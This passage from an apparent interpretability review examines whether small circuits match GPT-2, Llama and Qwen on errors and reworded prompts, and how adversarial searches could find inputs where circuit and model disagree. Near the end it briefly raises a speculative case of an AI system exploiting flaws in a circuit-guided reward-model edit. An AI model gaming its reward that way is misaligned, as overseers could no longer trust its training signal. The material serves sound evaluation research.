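The automatic methods may have missed the model's mistakes because they were given so few examples. The 13,000 prompts used to find the indirect object circuits contained only 135 errors, so the errors had little influence on which edges the methods kept. Zhang and colleagues ran ACDC again with half of the total weight on the errors. Agreement on the errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

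Over 100,000 prompts at the model's error rate, that change would add about 245 matches on wrong answers but lose about 7,600 on right ones. Searching with 500 errors and 500 correct answers gave a similar result, with the circuit matching the model on 44.2% of wrong answers and 91.4% of right ones.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma's gaps persisted even though it got 38.4% of the harder science questions wrong in the data used to find its circuits.

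A simpler possibility is that the circuit ranks prompts much as the model does but favours the right name too strongly. Adding a constant to the logit of the giver's name should then reproduce the model's errors. Doing so raised error agreement on indirect object identification, but even when the circuit erred as often as the model, it did not reliably err on the same prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also tried taking the replacement activity from prompts that the model had answered wrongly, which increased error agreement. As a control, shifting the logits by a constant increased it at least as much, with about the same loss of correct agreement, so the improvement is not evidence that these replacements recovered a missing mechanism.

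For Qwen on the harder science questions, adjusting the output separately for each answer letter worked better than the adjustment did for the two names. With a circuit of about 2% of the edges, it raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3% on 169 held-out questions. Part of this circuit's disagreement with the model therefore came from a bias toward some letters. Adjusting the output can correct such a bias but doesn't show where in the model it comes from.

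### Restoring what the circuit left out

The remaining possibility is that the mistakes depend on components outside the circuit. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding components to the published indirect object circuit, which they call $C_0$, until it reproduced more errors.

They considered all 144 heads at each of 25 positions, such as the first mention of the giver or the last token of the prompt. Leaving out the 26 combinations already in the circuit gives 3,574 possible additions. Testing every addition at every step would take too long, so they used gradients to estimate which ones would help most. They then ran the model with the best four separately, with every pair of those four, and with the top 4, 8 and 16 together. At each step, they kept the proposal with the highest value of

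$$J(C) = A_{\text{err}}(C) - 8\,\big[A_{\text{ok}}(C_0) - A_{\text{ok}}(C) - 0.005\big]_+ - \lambda P(C).$$

The first term rewards error agreement. The second is zero while correct agreement stays within half a percentage point of the original circuit's, and beyond that it subtracts eight points for every further point lost. $P(C)$ is the average number of head outputs added per prompt, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each. At the higher of the two values of $\lambda$ tested, an added output had to raise error agreement by 0.2 points to offset its penalty.

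After the search, they used separate prompts with different pairs of names to find and remove additions that contributed little. The final extension has 63 nodes, each a head at a particular position. The extended circuit is more than three times the size of the original but still contains less than 4% of the model's head outputs.

The model made 225 errors on 26,000 new prompts. Extending the circuit raised its agreement with the model on those errors from 14.2 to 75.1% (137 more matches) and lowered its agreement on the model's correct answers from 99.34 to 98.93% (106 fewer matches). Overall agreement barely showed the change, rising from 98.6 to 98.7%.

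Adding any 63 nodes might help, since a larger circuit is closer to the full model. Random extensions with the same structure had error agreements between 17.3% and 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%. Adding random nodes therefore doubled the error agreement, but even the best random set was far behind the chosen one. Shifting the original circuit's logits until its correct agreement was also 98.93% gave an error agreement of only 20.4%, so a general lean towards the giver does not explain the improvement.

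The extended circuit still makes many mistakes that the model does not. The same percentages imply that it chooses the giver on about 445 of the 26,000 prompts, almost twice as often as the model, and the model makes the same mistake on only 169 of those. On a fresh set of 5,200 prompts, the loss of correct agreement was 0.85 points, more than the half-point limit that Zhang and colleagues had set.

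The result under resample ablation is more persuasive because both kinds of agreement improved. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the 63 nodes under mean ablation, but with resample ablation the extension raised error agreement from 40.9 to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4 to 97.7%. It thus removed almost three quarters of the cases in which the circuit named the giver and the model did not. The circuit also wrongly names the giver in the worst matched pairs, so some of those failures may come from missing heads. Nobody seems to have tried the extension on those pairs.

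### How the object leads to the wrong name

Zhang and colleagues then traced the 137 newly reproduced mistakes through the extended circuit. Most of them pass through the S-inhibition heads, which normally reduce the name movers' attention to the giver's name. The original circuit already included these heads, but with the 63 additions they read the giver's name differently, and the name movers attend to it more.

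To confirm this, they took the change in what the S-inhibition heads read from the giver's second mention and inserted it into the queries that determine where the original circuit's name movers attend. They changed nothing else. The original circuit then made the same mistake as the model on 120 of the 137 prompts.

The object causes some of the change. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues replaced the object with "snack" in a copy, so "gave a bone to" became "gave a snack to". They ran the extended circuit on the original prompt but had the added heads read the object's content from the copy, without changing how much those heads attended to it. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the substitution while holding the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so the object acts largely through those heads.

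The substitution experiment shows one way the object could interfere with the choice of name, as Variengien had suspected. It doesn't establish which property of the object matters. It also covers prompts the model gets wrong, whereas the kisses and necklaces that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found were in prompts it got right.

A second route starts at the recipient's name, where the extension restores five first-layer heads. Together with later MLPs, these heads change the keys that the name movers match against their query. As a result, the ordinary name movers attend less to the right name, while the negative name movers, which lower the score of whatever name they attend to, attend to it more.

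The original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 mistakes when the altered keys were inserted at the recipient's name, and none when they were inserted at other positions instead. At least 18 of the mistakes can therefore arise by either route.

Wang and colleagues chose not to trace the keys because they reasoned that the recipient's name comes so early in the sentence that its keys probably contain little information about the task. This seems true of most prompts. Two of the five restored heads were already in their circuit as duplicate token heads, but only at the second mention of the giver.

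## Do circuits hold when the same task is worded differently?

The published indirect object circuit checks for repetition only at the giver's second mention, so it may not match the model on a prompt that also repeats the recipient's name. Rewording prompts like this is another structured way to find disagreement. It doesn't need a huge sample, because researchers can write each variant to break an assumption of the claimed algorithm.

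When a task is reworded, we can ask whether the old circuit still matches the model and, separately, whether a search on the new prompts would find a different circuit. The old circuit can fail even if the model uses the same heads, because the model may need connections for the new wording that it didn't need for the old prompts.

### Repeating the recipient's name

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) asked both questions about the indirect object circuit. Their double variant puts "Mary was happy" between the opening clause about the store and the sentence where John gives a drink, so both names occur twice. The triple variant adds "Mary sat on a bench" before the last sentence.

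The claimed algorithm discards every repeated name, so on these prompts it has no name left to output. GPT-2 small still gives the recipient's name a higher logit than the other name on about 89% of the double prompts. Wang and colleagues tried similar prompts, but only on the full model. Nainani and colleagues also ran the circuit, using mean ablation and 200 prompts of each kind. The table gives the average logit differences. The last column shows results for a version of the circuit with extra connections, described below.

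| Prompts | Full model | Published circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | – |
| Recipient named twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| Recipient named three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The circuit succeeds on prompts where its own algorithm should fail, and it outperforms the model it is supposed to explain. The gap between the circuit's average and the model's grows from 0.37 on the original prompts to 1.95 on the triple variant. This mismatch is visible in the averages, so finding it doesn't require searching for rare prompts in the tail.

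Nainani and colleagues call the cause "S2 hacking", after their label for the second mention of the subject, who is the giver. It works as follows:

1. In the full model, the heads that detect repetition respond to the second mention of both names.
2. The circuit includes these heads only at the giver's second mention. Elsewhere, the ablation replaces their output with an average, which removes the signal that the recipient's name is repeated too.
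3. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive a repetition signal for the giver alone, and they steer the name movers away from that name.
4. The name movers attend to the recipient and copy the right answer.

The attention patterns support this account. In the full model, one S-inhibition head (head 6 in layer 8) attends about equally to the two second mentions, but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to the giver's as to the other. The imbalance starts in a duplicate token head in layer 3 and passes through two induction heads in layer 5. Two other S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the giver even in the full model, which may explain why it still gets most of these prompts right.

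The hard part of the new task is deciding which of two repeated names to discard, and researchers make that decision for the circuit. Before running the circuit on a double prompt, they have to mark which second mention refers to the giver, whose name is the wrong answer.

To find out how the full model handles the new prompts, Nainani and colleagues restored connections from other words to the duplicate token and previous token heads. Connections from the recipient's later mentions brought the circuit closest to the model. They then repeated the original search for influential heads and found no strong candidates outside the circuit. The extended circuits have the same 26 heads as the original but more edges, with 120 for the double variant and 130 for the triple, up from 110.

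Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well, since the published circuit's edges make up 92% and 85% of the extended circuits. These percentages are high partly because they built the extended circuits by adding to the published one. On the double variant, the extension improves the match only slightly, from 0.60 above the model to 0.50 below it. The triple variant is more convincing, because the error shrinks from 1.95 to 0.25. The model seems to reuse the same heads, but the published circuit alone poorly predicts what the model does on these prompts.

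### Running one variant's circuit on another

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* applies the same idea to many more variants. It covers 32 variants of four tasks in GPT-2 small and two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

- indirect object identification (7 variants)
- entity binding (17), where the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them
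- addition (5)
- sequence completion (3), where the model continues a repeated list of names

For each variant, the researchers used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges from 600 prompts. They then ran it on test prompts from another variant and compared its normalised faithfulness with that of the circuit found on that other variant. If $f(C_i, D_j)$ is the faithfulness of variant $i$'s circuit on variant $j$'s prompts, the shortfall is

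$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j).$$

Some shortfall could come from the choice of test prompts. The researchers therefore drew two random resamples of each variant's test set and measured how much the same circuit's score differed between them. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of these differences as the variant's noise floor. A transfer fails only if its shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors.

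Of the 136 pairs tested, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. The table lists those seven and gives their shortfalls in percentage points of faithfulness. Edge overlap is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| Model | Variants (A / B) | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on A | Edge overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
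| GPT-2 small | Names / letters | 27.0 | 12.7 | 0.30 |
| Llama | Names / letters | 14.2 | 10.1 | 0.38 |
| Qwen | Names / letters | 7.8 | 26.9 | 0.39 |
| Llama | Three people / added sentence | 6.4 | 24.2 | 0.47 |
| Llama | First box / eighth box | 39.0 | 18.1 | 0.45 |
| Qwen | Third box / eighth box | 53.8 | 12.1 | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Fourth box / eighth box | 30.1 | 5.9 | 0.48 |

For comparison, circuits found on two halves of the same variant have an overlap of 0.58, and two random sets of 5% of the edges have an overlap of 0.026. The circuits in the table therefore share far more edges than they would by chance, but one can't be used in place of another.

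Few of these failures come from what most people would call rewording. In the box prompts, the sentence stays the same and only the box in question changes. The letter prompts replace "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y" and end with the word "Person", so the model only has to supply a letter. It can therefore use what followed "Person" earlier in the prompt, a cue that ordinary names don't provide.

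The noise floor also doesn't cover variation in the discovery step. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on prompts that name the giver first scores 0.85 on prompts with both name orders, while the circuit found on both orders together scores 0.73. The giver-first circuit also scores higher on the letter prompts, at 0.77 compared with 0.56. The choice of discovery prompts can matter about as much as the change being tested, and an apparently successful transfer may only mean that the target variant's own circuit was poor.

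Still, the result for names and letters seems solid. It occurs in all three models. In GPT-2 small, it persists when the researchers measure each edge's effect by ablating the edge directly instead of estimating the effect from gradients. The shortfalls are then 28 and 29 points.

One of the indirect object variants closely resembles Nainani and colleagues' double prompts, because it adds a sentence such as "Mary was talking on the phone" in the middle. On these prompts, the circuit found by direct ablation on ordinary two-person sentences has a faithfulness of 0.95, with no sign of the overshoot that Nainani and colleagues saw. This circuit includes each of its edges at every position, so the repeated recipient's name can also affect its output. The patch input repeats the recipient's name too, because it changes only the giver's second mention. This fits the explanation that the overshoot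 came from ablating particular positions, though this circuit is also much larger, with about 1,600 edges.

### Different edges, same mechanism?

Wu and colleagues consider variation between individual prompts largely benign, but they are much more concerned about variation between templates. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from several templates of the same task, then measured how much the circuits overlapped. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none between groups.

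They scored edges with their own method, CEAP, which moves from the patch input to the clean input in small steps. At each step, it multiplies the gradient by the actual change in the edge's activity, whereas EAP-IG assumes the same change at every step. They report that prompts also separated by template in indirect object identification and greater-than, and in a second model, Pythia-160M. We therefore can't infer from the published greater-than circuit's success on its one sentence frame how it would do on others.

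Wu and colleagues argue that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible because people can phrase the task in endless ways. When they patched a circuit from one prompt into another to encourage plural verbs, the model favored singular verbs instead, so someone who relied on one prompt's circuit would have been misled.

They hoped that models trained to have few nonzero weights might use one circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates did overlap more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different *tasks*, by a comparable amount. The increase may therefore only mean that a smaller network has to reuse its parts.

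They suggest, as one remedy, defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would give researchers a practical way to set the scope of a claim. But it would make the claim "one circuit performs this task" true by definition, and users would still need to know in advance whether a new prompt belonged to the task.

The argument from overlap assumes that circuits with different edges work differently. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and found a case where it fails. In their main task, the model sees a string of random words, then the start of the same string again, and has to copy the word that came next. They kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were in the model's training data. They used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they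 used words from four frequency bands and one mixed sample, with three independent sets of prompts for each band and for the mixed sample.

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032. These differences were too large to attribute to chance but comparable to the variation between repeated searches. In the largest model, even circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.385 on average.

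To see whether the extra edges did anything special for their own band, Makou and colleagues started from the core of edges that appeared in all five conditions. They added the edges found in only one band and measured the gain in accuracy on each kind of prompt. Their measure is

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the edges' own condition}}.$$

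This value should be far below 1 if the added edges performed a computation needed only for rare words, but it ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest. The edges still had a small advantage on their own band, but it was no longer significant with mean ablation instead of resample ablation. A larger core of edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

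A negative result like this could also come from a test that can't detect real differences. To check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the cue. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the original test detected differences in both edges and function. They therefore conclude that different edges alone don't establish different mechanisms. But their circuits don't specify token positions, so the study can't rule out differences at that level, which is where S2 hacking arises.

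This doesn't refute Wu and colleagues, because it concerns word frequency rather than wording. The near-zero overlap between template groups is also a much larger difference than the small gaps between frequency bands. But overlap can't establish whether two templates use different mechanisms, as the addition variants in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* show. In Llama, the circuit for sums such as "10 + 50 =" has an overlap of only 0.35 with the circuit for "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:". That is lower than in six of the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction. Yet the circuit for written-out questions scores 0.90 on symbolic sums, close to the 0.93 scored by the symbolic circuit, and the symbolic circuit does slightly better on written-out questions than the circuit found for them. To show that agreement templates use different mechanisms, researchers would need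 to run each group's circuits on the other group's prompts.

When one circuit works on another's inputs but not the reverse, this is weaker evidence that they use different mechanisms than when both fail. In the largest model that Makou and colleagues tested, circuits for common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer words, while circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common ones. They attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. Size can't explain the 86 one-way pairs in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, where all circuits have the same budget of edges, but differences in circuit quality might explain some of them.

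### Grouping prompts before the search

If a task does involve several mechanisms, a high average score won't reveal them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* shows this by mixing addition and entity binding prompts in equal numbers and using EAP-IG to find one circuit for both in Llama. The separate addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the separate entity binding circuit had 0.12 on addition, so neither worked on the other task. The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. It was largely a union of the two, with 28% of its edges in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity binding circuit.

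With plain edge attribution patching, the effect didn't occur in two of nine mixtures, including this one, where the mixed circuit scored only 0.08 on entity binding. But a good score on a mixed dataset doesn't imply a single mechanism.

Their proposed solution is to sort the prompts into groups first and then run an ordinary circuit search on each group. The paper tests one way to do the sorting:

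1. Score every edge's effect on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total effect.
3. Compress these patterns to 20 numbers per prompt.
4. Use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar patterns.

When given prompts from different tasks, the method produced clusters that each contained prompts from only one task. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. But its clusters produced circuits that clearly specialized in different variants for only four of those pairs, compared with two when the prompts were split at random. For pairs that transferred in at least one direction, the clusters were not consistently better than random splits.

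In the comparisons within a task, the researchers also told the algorithm how many groups to look for, which nobody would know for an unfamiliar dataset. The method groups prompts by the edges that matter to them, but two groups may differ in their edges and still work the same way, a problem Makou and colleagues identified. The researchers treat the groups as hypotheses and test them by running each group's circuit on the other prompts, which seems right. They leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group, so someone with several circuits for a task wouldn't know which one to use.

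### A circuit for one prompt

At the extreme, every prompt can have its own circuit. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for the connections that produce a model's answer to one particular question. Wu and Barez give the example of a clinician who needs to know why a medical AI recommended surgery for one patient, not just how it handles medical questions in general.

Searching on a single prompt works badly at first because the edge scores are noisy and can't be averaged over other prompts. Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit found on a paraphrase sometimes matched the model on the original prompt better than the circuit found on the original. So they generate nine paraphrases, find a circuit from each of the ten versions, test all ten circuits on the original prompt and keep the best. For indirect object identification, the "paraphrases" are other prompts from the dataset.

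A circuit's score on a prompt is $1 - \min(U, 1)$, where $U$ is its unfaithfulness on that prompt. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, averaged 0.6. A search on the original prompt alone needed about 200,000 edges, more than half the model, to do as well. The score suits this purpose because a few tiny denominators can't dominate the average, but it would be a poor tool for finding the worst inputs because it is zero whether $U$ is 1 or 80.

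Choosing the best of ten circuits on the same prompt used to score them also favors circuits that match the model by luck. Wu and Barez offer some evidence that the matches are not only luck. For one indirect object prompt, the ten candidate circuits and a circuit for the whole task, each with 500 edges, all shared 66 edges. In a separate experiment on gender bias in GPT-2 small, they used the best and worst circuits for each prompt to choose gender-related features to switch off. Switching off the features from the best circuits reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits, compared with 0.23 for the worst.

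A circuit for one prompt applies only to that prompt, so the clinician can't use it to predict whether the model would treat the next patient's case the same way. The clinician would need a second circuit to compare with the first, and the two could have different edges even if the model reached both answers by the same process.

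## Can a directed search find worse inputs than random sampling?

A directed search can probably find worse inputs than random sampling, but the evidence comes from related problems. No published work seems to have used gradients to search for prompts on which a language model's circuit fails.

Random sampling draws each pair of prompts independently. A directed search starts with one pair, changes it, and keeps the change if the circuit and the full model now diverge more. It can therefore reach combinations too rare to turn up in a random sample.

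### Two prompts to search over

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of clean inputs that belong to the task, and $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}(x)$ the set of patch inputs allowed with the clean input $x$. The search tries to find

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{D},\; \tilde{x} \in \tilde{\mathcal{D}}(x)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(M(x) \,\|\, C(x, \tilde{x})\right).$$

The second set is the same for every $x$ under mixed pairing but not under matched pairing.

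Because the circuit's answer depends on the patch input, the circuit and the full model can disagree only slightly on a clean prompt with one patch input and severely with another. For one of the docstring prompts that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, the correct answer is `port`. The circuit's top prediction is `port` with one patch input, `file` with a second and `item` with a third.

One could average over patch inputs and maximise only over $x$ to find clean prompts that the circuit handles badly in general. Maximising over both is a harsher test, because it also finds prompts that the circuit handles badly only with particular patch inputs.

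### Trying every prompt

For a small template, we can skip the search and test every prompt. Hanna and colleagues built their greater-than prompts from 120 nouns and 768 valid years, which gives 92,160 prompts. (Elsewhere they state a narrower range of years, which would allow at most 81,480 prompts.) Each prompt has one matched patch input, its 01 version, so running the circuit 92,160 times would give the true maximum disagreement for this template.

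That is far fewer than the million matched pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew. A million even draws from this pool would include each prompt about 11 times on average and miss only about two prompts. The ten worst pairs should then nearly all be copies of one prompt, but the list contains five different prompts, each appearing one to three times. The list probably comes from a smaller sample or a larger pool, so its top value of 0.60 nats may not be the true maximum.

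Mixed pairing allows up to 1,080 patch inputs (120 nouns in each of nine centuries), or about 100 million pairs. That is a hundred times the published sample, but still feasible to run on a model as small as GPT-2 small.

Indirect object identification has too many input pairs to test them all. Wang and colleagues drew names from a list of 100. If they also had 20 places and 20 objects, a single template would yield 100 × 99 × 20 × 20 = 3.96 million clean prompts. Each has 970,200 matched patch inputs with three different names, for a total of nearly four trillion pairs. At 10,000 pairs a second, testing them would take about 12 years.

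### Changing one word at a time

A method that uses less compute is to try every word in one slot, keep the word that gives the worst result, and move on to the next slot. A matched indirect object pair has seven slots: the place, the object, the two clean names and the three patch names. One pass takes about 540 runs of the circuit.

The numbers in this illustration are invented:

| Slot searched | Change kept | Divergence (nats) |
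|---|---|---|
| Start: John gives Mary a drink at the store | – | 0.4 |
| Object | drink → kiss | 1.5 |
| Place | store → garden | 1.8 |
| First patch name | Amy → John | 4.9 |
| Object again | kiss → necklace | 5.6 |

If no other single change raises the divergence, the search stops at 5.6 nats. A worse pair may still exist. Suppose that changing the giver to Rachel and the gift to a basketball would raise the divergence to 8 nats, but either change alone would lower it to 5. The search would miss this pair because it would have to accept a lower value first.

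Restarting the search from other pairs reduces this problem. If one of the starting points is the worst pair from a random sample, the search will end with a pair at least as bad. We still need random sampling to estimate how common such failures are, because the search doesn't measure that.

Evolutionary search keeps many candidates at once. It randomly changes words in the worst pairs and can combine pairs, for example by joining the clean prompt of one to the patch prompt of another. *Was it Slander?* (2024) uses this kind of search to reconstruct the input that led a language model to produce a given output. Its search needs only the model's output probabilities, not its gradients.

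The best evidence that greedy steps beat random draws on a circuit is Wang and colleagues' completeness test, although it searches over attention heads instead of prompts. The test removes a set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the full model and compares what is left:

$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|,$$

where $F$ is the logit difference averaged over prompts. Ten random sets gave small values, as did removing each class of heads in turn, so the circuit looked complete. Wang and colleagues then built $K$ greedily. At each step, they sampled ten of the remaining heads and removed the one that scored highest. Only this search turned up the gap of 3.09.

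The paper describes the search as maximising the gap between circuit and model, but its pseudocode picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score. The gaps found are real either way, though a search that followed the pseudocode might have missed larger ones.

The greedy search also found similarly large gaps in the cruder circuit that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, even though the two circuits were easy to tell apart using random sets. A strong enough search may find large gaps in every circuit, in which case the largest gap alone is a poor way to rank them.

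*MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to remove edges from GPT-2 small one at a time, rewarding it for keeping the KL divergence low. Like the completeness test, it searches for a set of components using a fixed set of prompts.

### Using gradients to choose the words

Trying every word becomes expensive when a slot can hold any of the 50,000 or so tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimated the effect of every possible swap at once. They wanted to fool text classifiers, but the estimate works for any differentiable score $L$. If $e_{\text{old}}$ is the embedding of the current token and $e_{\text{new}}$ that of a candidate, then

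$$\text{estimated change in } L = (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla_{e} L.$$

The gradient $\nabla_e L$ has one value for each number in the embedding. With two-number embeddings, if the gradient is (0.5, 1) and a swap changes the embedding by (−1, 2), the estimated increase in $L$ is 0.5 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 1.5. For a 20-token prompt, one gradient calculation can score a million possible swaps.

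Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly changed single characters in news articles to make a classifier mislabel them. Their search kept the ten most promising sequences of changes at each step. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when they required the classifier to be 90% confident in the wrong answer. Keeping only the best sequence worked less well, and random character changes did much worse.

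For a circuit, $L$ is the KL divergence. A clean token affects both the full model's answer and the circuit's, so its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_{e} L = \sum_t \ln\frac{M_t}{C_t}\, \nabla_{e} M_t \;-\; \sum_t \frac{M_t}{C_t}\, \nabla_{e} C_t.$$

The first part passes through the full model and the second through the circuit's edges in the ablated run. A patch token affects only the circuit's answer. With $c_t$ for the circuit's logit for token $t$ and $\tilde{e}$ for the patch token's embedding,

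$$\nabla_{\tilde{e}} L = \sum_t (C_t - M_t)\, \nabla_{\tilde{e}}\, c_t.$$

In the worst matched pair, the circuit gives "Jacob" a probability close to 1, while the model strongly favours "Stephen". This makes the weight $C_t - M_t$ large and positive for "Jacob" and large and negative for "Stephen", so the search scores patch words higher if they push the circuit further towards "Jacob".

This gradient runs backwards from the circuit's output, through the ablated edges and the recorded patch activity, to the patch tokens. If the code stores that activity as fixed numbers, the gradient for the patch tokens will wrongly be zero. Under matched pairing, the object appears in both prompts and must change in both, so the estimate is the sum of the two gradients.

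The gradient estimate is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a whole word is a large one. Current methods therefore use the gradient to make a shortlist and then test the candidates. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) does this to look for a 20-token system prompt that brings back a trait in a fine-tuned model. At each step, it tries 64 single-token swaps, each drawn from the 128 tokens with the best gradients at that position, and keeps the best. The search succeeded on the Gemma and OLMo models but not on Qwen, though such a prompt may still exist for Qwen. Similarly, a circuit may still disagree with its full model on some input that the search didn't find.

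Gradients would add little within the original templates, since trying all 100 names takes only 100 runs. They would help more with much longer word lists.

The closest existing work seems to be *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). It finds the circuit for a task and then generates inputs that the full model gets wrong, to locate the weak points in the circuit. The circuit may well make the same errors, so the two may not disagree on these inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest using worst-case scores in automatic circuit discovery but leave this to future work.

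### Searching for disagreement between two networks

Software testers have run directed searches for inputs on which two whole neural networks disagree. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, start with an input $x$ that several networks all assign to the same class $c$. They pick one network, $F_j$, and adjust the input by gradient ascent to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

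Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$. The first two terms keep the other networks predicting $c$ while pushing $F_j$ away from it. The last term activates a neuron $n$ that no earlier test has activated, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the terms. Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks on five datasets and found each disagreement in less than a second, on average, on a laptop.

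They added the neuron term because a search for disagreement alone may keep finding the same fault. A search on the docstring circuit could have this problem too, since one patch input already dominates the circuit's worst mixed pairs.

Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique*, do without gradients. Their tool, DAEGEN, sets one random pixel of an image $x$ to a random value and keeps the new image $x'$ if it raises the score

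$$|f_1(x') - f_2(x')| - c\,\|x' - x\|.$$

The first term is the difference between the two networks' outputs, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the original image. The constant $c$ sets the size of the penalty.

DAEGEN found a disagreement in every case on handwritten digits and driving scenes. The best of three DeepXplore settings succeeded on 83.1% of the digits and 92.7% of the driving scenes. In a separate comparison on photographs, DAEGEN succeeded in 99.2% of cases and two other gradient-free methods in 73.1% and 76.9%. That comparison favours DAEGEN because the other two methods were designed to fool a single network, and Matos Júnior and colleagues checked only afterwards whether a second network disagreed.

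These results suggest that changing one word at a time could work well for circuits, although neither tool searches for the *largest* disagreement. DAEGEN stops at the first image on which the networks give different answers. Text is also harder to search than images, because changing one word may produce a sentence that no longer belongs to the task, while a photograph remains a photograph after a slight change.

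### Staying within the task

A search that can use any token will soon produce inputs outside the task. Suppose it turns the sentence about Mary and John into one that ends "the capital of France is". The full model predicts "Paris", the circuit for indirect objects doesn't, and the divergence is very large. This isn't evidence against the circuit, because nobody claimed that it stores facts about France. The patch input has the same problem, since gibberish there could produce activity unlike any that the circuit receives during the task.

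The image tools deal with this by restricting the changes. In one setting, DeepXplore can only make the whole picture lighter or darker. When it tests Android malware detectors, it can add entries to an app's manifest file but can't delete any, so the app keeps working. The equivalent for a circuit is to allow only words from the template's lists.

*Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (2021) reports that allowing more token changes makes it easier to flip a classifier's prediction but leaves the text less natural. When Ebrahimi and colleagues switched from changing characters to changing words, they required each replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they ruled out replacing common function words. With at most two replacements per sentence, they could fool the classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified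 correctly.

Even the original template can produce sentences no one would write. One patch input in the random sample for indirect objects begins "Then, Joseph and Joseph went to the garden". A random sample contains few such inputs, but a directed search would select for them if they raised the divergence. It would also favor inputs that score high only because of a fault in the measurement.

Word lists can also be too narrow. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ask what would happen if Mary secretly planned to give an atomic bomb. The sentence would still have a giver and a recipient, so I think a circuit for indirect objects should handle it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the sentence frame, allow any suitable noun, and accept a prompt only if the full model's top answer is one of the two names. Requiring the *correct* name would exclude the model's own mistakes, which the circuit should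 also reproduce.

Whoever proposes a circuit can specify in advance which inputs the claim covers. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) limits its main claim to a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. It also gives an example of a prompt outside the list for which the claim fails.

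## Can a circuit be built to match the model on every input?

The full model counts as a circuit that matches itself on every input. It is harder to say whether a circuit small enough to study can also match it on every input. For small image networks, researchers have proved that a circuit and the full model agree closely over tiny regions around a few chosen images. These methods don't yet work for language models, where it is more practical to find the inputs where the two disagree most and feed them back into the search for the circuit.

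### Searching with the worst case in view

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest using their worst-case scores in automatic circuit discovery. They worry that something may seek out a circuit's rare failures. In their example, which they call speculative, researchers use a circuit to decide how to edit a reward model, the network that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. Training pushes the system towards behaviour that scores well, so the system may come to exploit inputs on which the edit fails.

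They describe the proposal only in words, but we can write it as an objective. Let $D_C(x, \tilde{x})$ be the KL divergence between the full model and circuit $C$ on a pair of inputs, and let $P$ be the set of allowed pairs. A method that looks for the best circuit with at most $k$ edges would normally solve

$$\min_{|C| \le k} \; \mathbb{E}\left[D_C(x, \tilde{x})\right].$$

The worst-case version replaces the mean with the maximum:

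$$\min_{|C| \le k} \; \max_{(x, \tilde{x}) \in P} D_C(x, \tilde{x}).$$

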